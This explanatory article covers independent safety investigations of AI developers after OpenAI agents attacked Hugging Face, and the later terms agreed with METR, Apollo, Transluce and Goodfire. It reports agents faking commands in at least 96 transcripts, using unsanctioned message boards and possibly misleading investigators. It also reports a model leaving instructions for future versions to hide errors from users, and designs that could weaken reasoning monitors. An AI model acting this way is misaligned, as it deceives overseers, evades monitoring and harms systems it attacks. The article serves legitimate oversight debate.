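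Relying on Sol for the analysis was a serious weakness, because Sol had taken part in the attack. About 5% of the agents ran on Sol, and the rest ran on an unreleased research model. The investigators found errors in Sol's analysis that they had missed for some time, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. But they could not have read that much material themselves in six days.

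The investigators also couldn't question the research model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and withdrawn from its own researchers too. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly either, so they had to ask for each set of data. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven agreed questions. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern and whether OpenAI's remedies would work. According to OpenAI, its agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and its own infrastructure remained compromised after 13 July, so the agreed dates left out some known events. METR had published a proposal for such investigations the day before it reached the agreement. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause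 investigations* reports that METR wanted outsiders to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. At OpenAI, METR's staff could not run the research model or analyse its training data.

### What OpenAI cut, and what the investigators held back

METR and Redwood could describe the broad scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning in the published report, although the investigators' private report to the company contained more than 100. The investigators paraphrased others and labeled the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. According to a statement on the first page of the published report, OpenAI cut nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions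 noted in the text.

OpenAI had kept more control in June, when its communications and legal team had to approve METR's whole post on GPT-5.6 Sol. But its influence on the Hugging Face report went beyond redaction, because the investigators made corrections and edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to its feedback. Readers can't tell what the report emphasised before those edits.

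In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues explain that METR's work depends on strong relationships with companies. They knew their report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after a serious incident. This affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, but they stand by their conclusions.

This is the closest thing to a documented case of evaluators softening a report to protect future access. The footnote shows that the pressure is real even for evaluators who take no money from the company. It doesn't show that these evaluators dropped or weakened any finding, and they disclosed the pressure voluntarily. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI's terms, not the investigators, and wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates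 an American plane crash.

OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the investigators' 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI writes in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment informed its analysis. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's account before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope, so their work doesn't confirm it.

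### Pledges, a letter and a one-page accord

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed evaluators who could publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match him, and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". According to the newsletter thezvi, the pledge also covers employee-level access.

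More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter that month calling for evaluators to have, at minimum, independent control of findings, broad access to the laboratories and protection from retaliation. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI executives signed at the end of September, listed independent evaluation among its four safety measures. The accord is one page long and doesn't specify how evaluators should work, so a company could comply with it and still fall far short of the letter's conditions.

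In October Reuters reported that the companies were offering evaluators less generous terms in private than in public. Two people familiar with the talks said that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals. One of the two people said the ideas under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

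Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

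Neither reply refutes the whole account. A right to approve a new evaluator's report is editorial control, whatever the reason for it. OpenAI's reply fits the terms of the Hugging Face report but not those of METR's evaluation in June. One of Reuters's sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

### What the companies agreed to

A week later, on 15 October, Anthropic announced its agreement with METR. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors in large banks. The comparison makes the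 arrangement look more independent than it is, because a bank cannot choose its regulator or remove the inspectors.

Anthropic is building three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may dispute in public. The top tier adds employee-like access, and METR was its only member in October. SecureBio started in the lowest tier by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

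Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but in October the two were still working out the terms of Faculty's access and reporting. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent, for example by holding no Anthropic shares and taking no funding from the company.

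OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's. A dash means that the term appears in neither the press accounts nor the announcements they quote.

| Agreement | Duration | Systems covered | Staff interviews | Redaction rights | Findings on unreleased models |
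|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | – | Internal systems, for assessing risks, incidents and practices | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | No separate ban reported |
| Anthropic and Faculty | – | Model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on intended behaviour | Undecided in October | Undecided in October. Anthropic reserves approval for new evaluators | Undecided in October |
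| OpenAI and METR | – | Its largest reinforcement learning run, with a second project on monitoring planned | – | Confidential information, under OpenAI's standard practice | – |
| OpenAI and Apollo | 4 months, six people | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Staff whom OpenAI selects. Apollo can suggest names | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Conclusions allowed, with limits on the evidence |
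| OpenAI and Transluce | 6 weeks, with about 8 more intended in 2027 | Alignment tests, their results and selected models | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | Confidential information, under OpenAI's standard practice | No public results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | – | Training runs and model internals | – | Confidential information, under OpenAI's standard practice | – |

Apollo has far more time than the Hugging Face investigators had. If its six researchers work full-time for four months, they will have about 500 working days between them, compared with 18 for the three people who spent six days at OpenAI in the summer. They will assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model's covert work against its developer's intentions:

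- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring subversion out.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff used them internally.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo's terms on evidence are unusually detailed. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo cannot publish this on the engineer's word alone. It needs a formal attestation from OpenAI or its own proof, such as a log. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

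OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because they make the company look bad. Apollo will find that promise hard to check without knowing what the withheld data contain.

### How the terms compare with the pledges

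Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to what Amodei promised. It gives staff real freedom to talk and lets METR challenge a redaction in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. But Anthropic has only partly kept the promise, because SecureBio still needs permission to publish and new evaluators may too. An "embedded" evaluation of Claude may therefore not be independent, depending on the evaluator's tier.

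OpenAI has done better on editorial independence than on access. Apollo can publish unfavourable conclusions, which is a clear improvement on a contract that requires OpenAI's approval to publish. However, Transluce may not discuss internal-only models, which outsiders have no other way to learn about. OpenAI intends Goodfire's work mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. thezvi compares this to contract work.

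The access OpenAI gives evaluators falls well short of what METR had proposed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's announcement, which offers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than METR's proposal for such an assessment. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluator's team. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, but Apollo can discuss confidential matters only with authorised employees, and formal conversations go on record.

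OpenAI linked the November agreements to its commitments under the White House accord. The accord is so vague that OpenAI may well have met those commitments, but the terms of the agreements don't meet the higher standard Altman pledged.

Recent dismissals at OpenAI may make interviews even less useful. In the autumn the company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal (*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*) that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and were not fired for raising safety concerns. The three dispute this account. Korbak had been on the team that worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, and he says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. He is hardly a neutral witness, but employees who saw the dismissals have an obvious reason to say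 less in a recorded interview.

### The dispute over Apollo's scope

The disagreement became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI interpreted Apollo's evaluation as covering only one part of one model's training, according to Infobae, citing TechCrunch. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and called it disappointing that Meinke was trying to influence decisions while talks were still open. Chen said evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, its transcripts and monitors, and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

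These two descriptions are compatible, because the run can be enormous and still be one part of a single model's training. The dispute is about reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Chen confirmed that the run used more computing power than any other reinforcement learning run OpenAI had carried out. According to the news site Elbadil, an OpenAI employee known as Roon went further and said it was the complete training run of a frontier model.

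The size of the run matters less than its relevance to Apollo's questions. Records of rewards and reasoning from one run are good evidence about the incentives in that run, but they provide little evidence about how other models behaved when OpenAI's staff used them for everyday work. Apollo would need that information to assess the claim about internal use. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, argued in a memo that the access was insufficient and that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

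Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, and OpenAI has not specified which part of Meinke's statement was wrong. The final limits on Apollo's access are therefore unknown, and no date for its final report has emerged. Transluce had already stated that its access was not comparable to an employee's. If Apollo finishes without reaching a conclusion, its terms allow it to list the questions it couldn't assess, and that list would be the best place for readers to start.

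### Trade secrets and phased pilots

The companies have serious reasons for caution. An evaluator who learns how a leading model works could remember the idea and pass it to a competitor, and security software would not detect it. Leaks also happen. On 1 September The Information published claims about a new technique in GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI opened an internal investigation. Attackers can also target evaluators. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its public infrastructure, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

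These risks justify company laptops, supervised work on the premises and a ban on taking designs away. A ban on working for two laboratories at once is harder to defend if it applies to whole organisations, because METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI and few other evaluators could replace it. If the ban applied to individuals, METR would only need to keep separate teams.

Model architecture, a model's internal design, is the hardest case. Anthropic keeps it off limits even to METR because of the risk of leaks. But some new designs might let a model do more of its thinking without writing it down, which the three researchers OpenAI fired had warned about. If such a design weakened a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, it would be a safety issue as well as a trade secret. METR could still measure how often the monitor misses bad behaviour without seeing the design, but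 it would have more trouble explaining the misses or predicting whether they will get worse with the next model.

Both companies also argue for starting small. Anthropic wants new evaluators to learn how its models operate and build a working relationship before they publish freely. OpenAI calls the November agreements a first phase and points out that standards for such work don't exist yet. METR's history at Anthropic supports this approach. METR reviewed a pilot risk report in October 2025, and one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems before March 2026. METR then received employee-like access in October 2026.

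The same argument is weaker for METR at OpenAI, because METR has tested OpenAI's models since GPT-4. METR also investigated the Hugging Face attack, and in October it published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, carried out with Redwood. The test found several new vulnerabilities, and The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI redacted some of the findings. OpenAI had worked with METR extensively by November, so the narrower terms probably reflect concern about secrecy more than a need to get acquainted. A phased pilot would be more convincing if the company published when the next phase will start and what access it will bring, as OpenAI has partly done for Transluce.

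### What insiders can examine, and what they leave to others

Embedded evaluators can study failures that never reach a customer. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was not meant for release, so API testing would not have revealed its behaviour. OpenAI has also reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions advising future versions to hide errors from users. An outsider who tests the finished model can't see the instructions, the rewards that may have encouraged them or the intermediate versions.

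Evaluators inside a company can also check explanations that API testers have to take on trust. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from agents that four companies were using internally. That risk depends on what the agents are allowed to do, who monitors them and whether the monitoring works, none of which customers can see. METR can also assess Anthropic's practices. None of OpenAI's four projects is mainly meant to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

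Evaluators who read agent transcripts inside a company still need independent logs to compare them with, because agents can falsify the transcripts. At least 96 of the Hugging Face transcripts contained commands that the agents had faked, so the transcript showed one action while the computer carried out another. The fakes investigators found were small, obvious tests, but better ones would have been harder to spot.

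Most of these projects also don't test the finished product. OpenAI had switched off its cybersecurity filters for the test. Wijk and colleagues thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but whether they would have prevented the attack was out of scope. The November agreements concentrate on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. They don't cover how often a paying customer can get past a filter, whether account bans stop a persistent attacker or how many harmless questions the service blocks. Faculty's adversarial testing of Claude might cover some of this, depending on its final terms.
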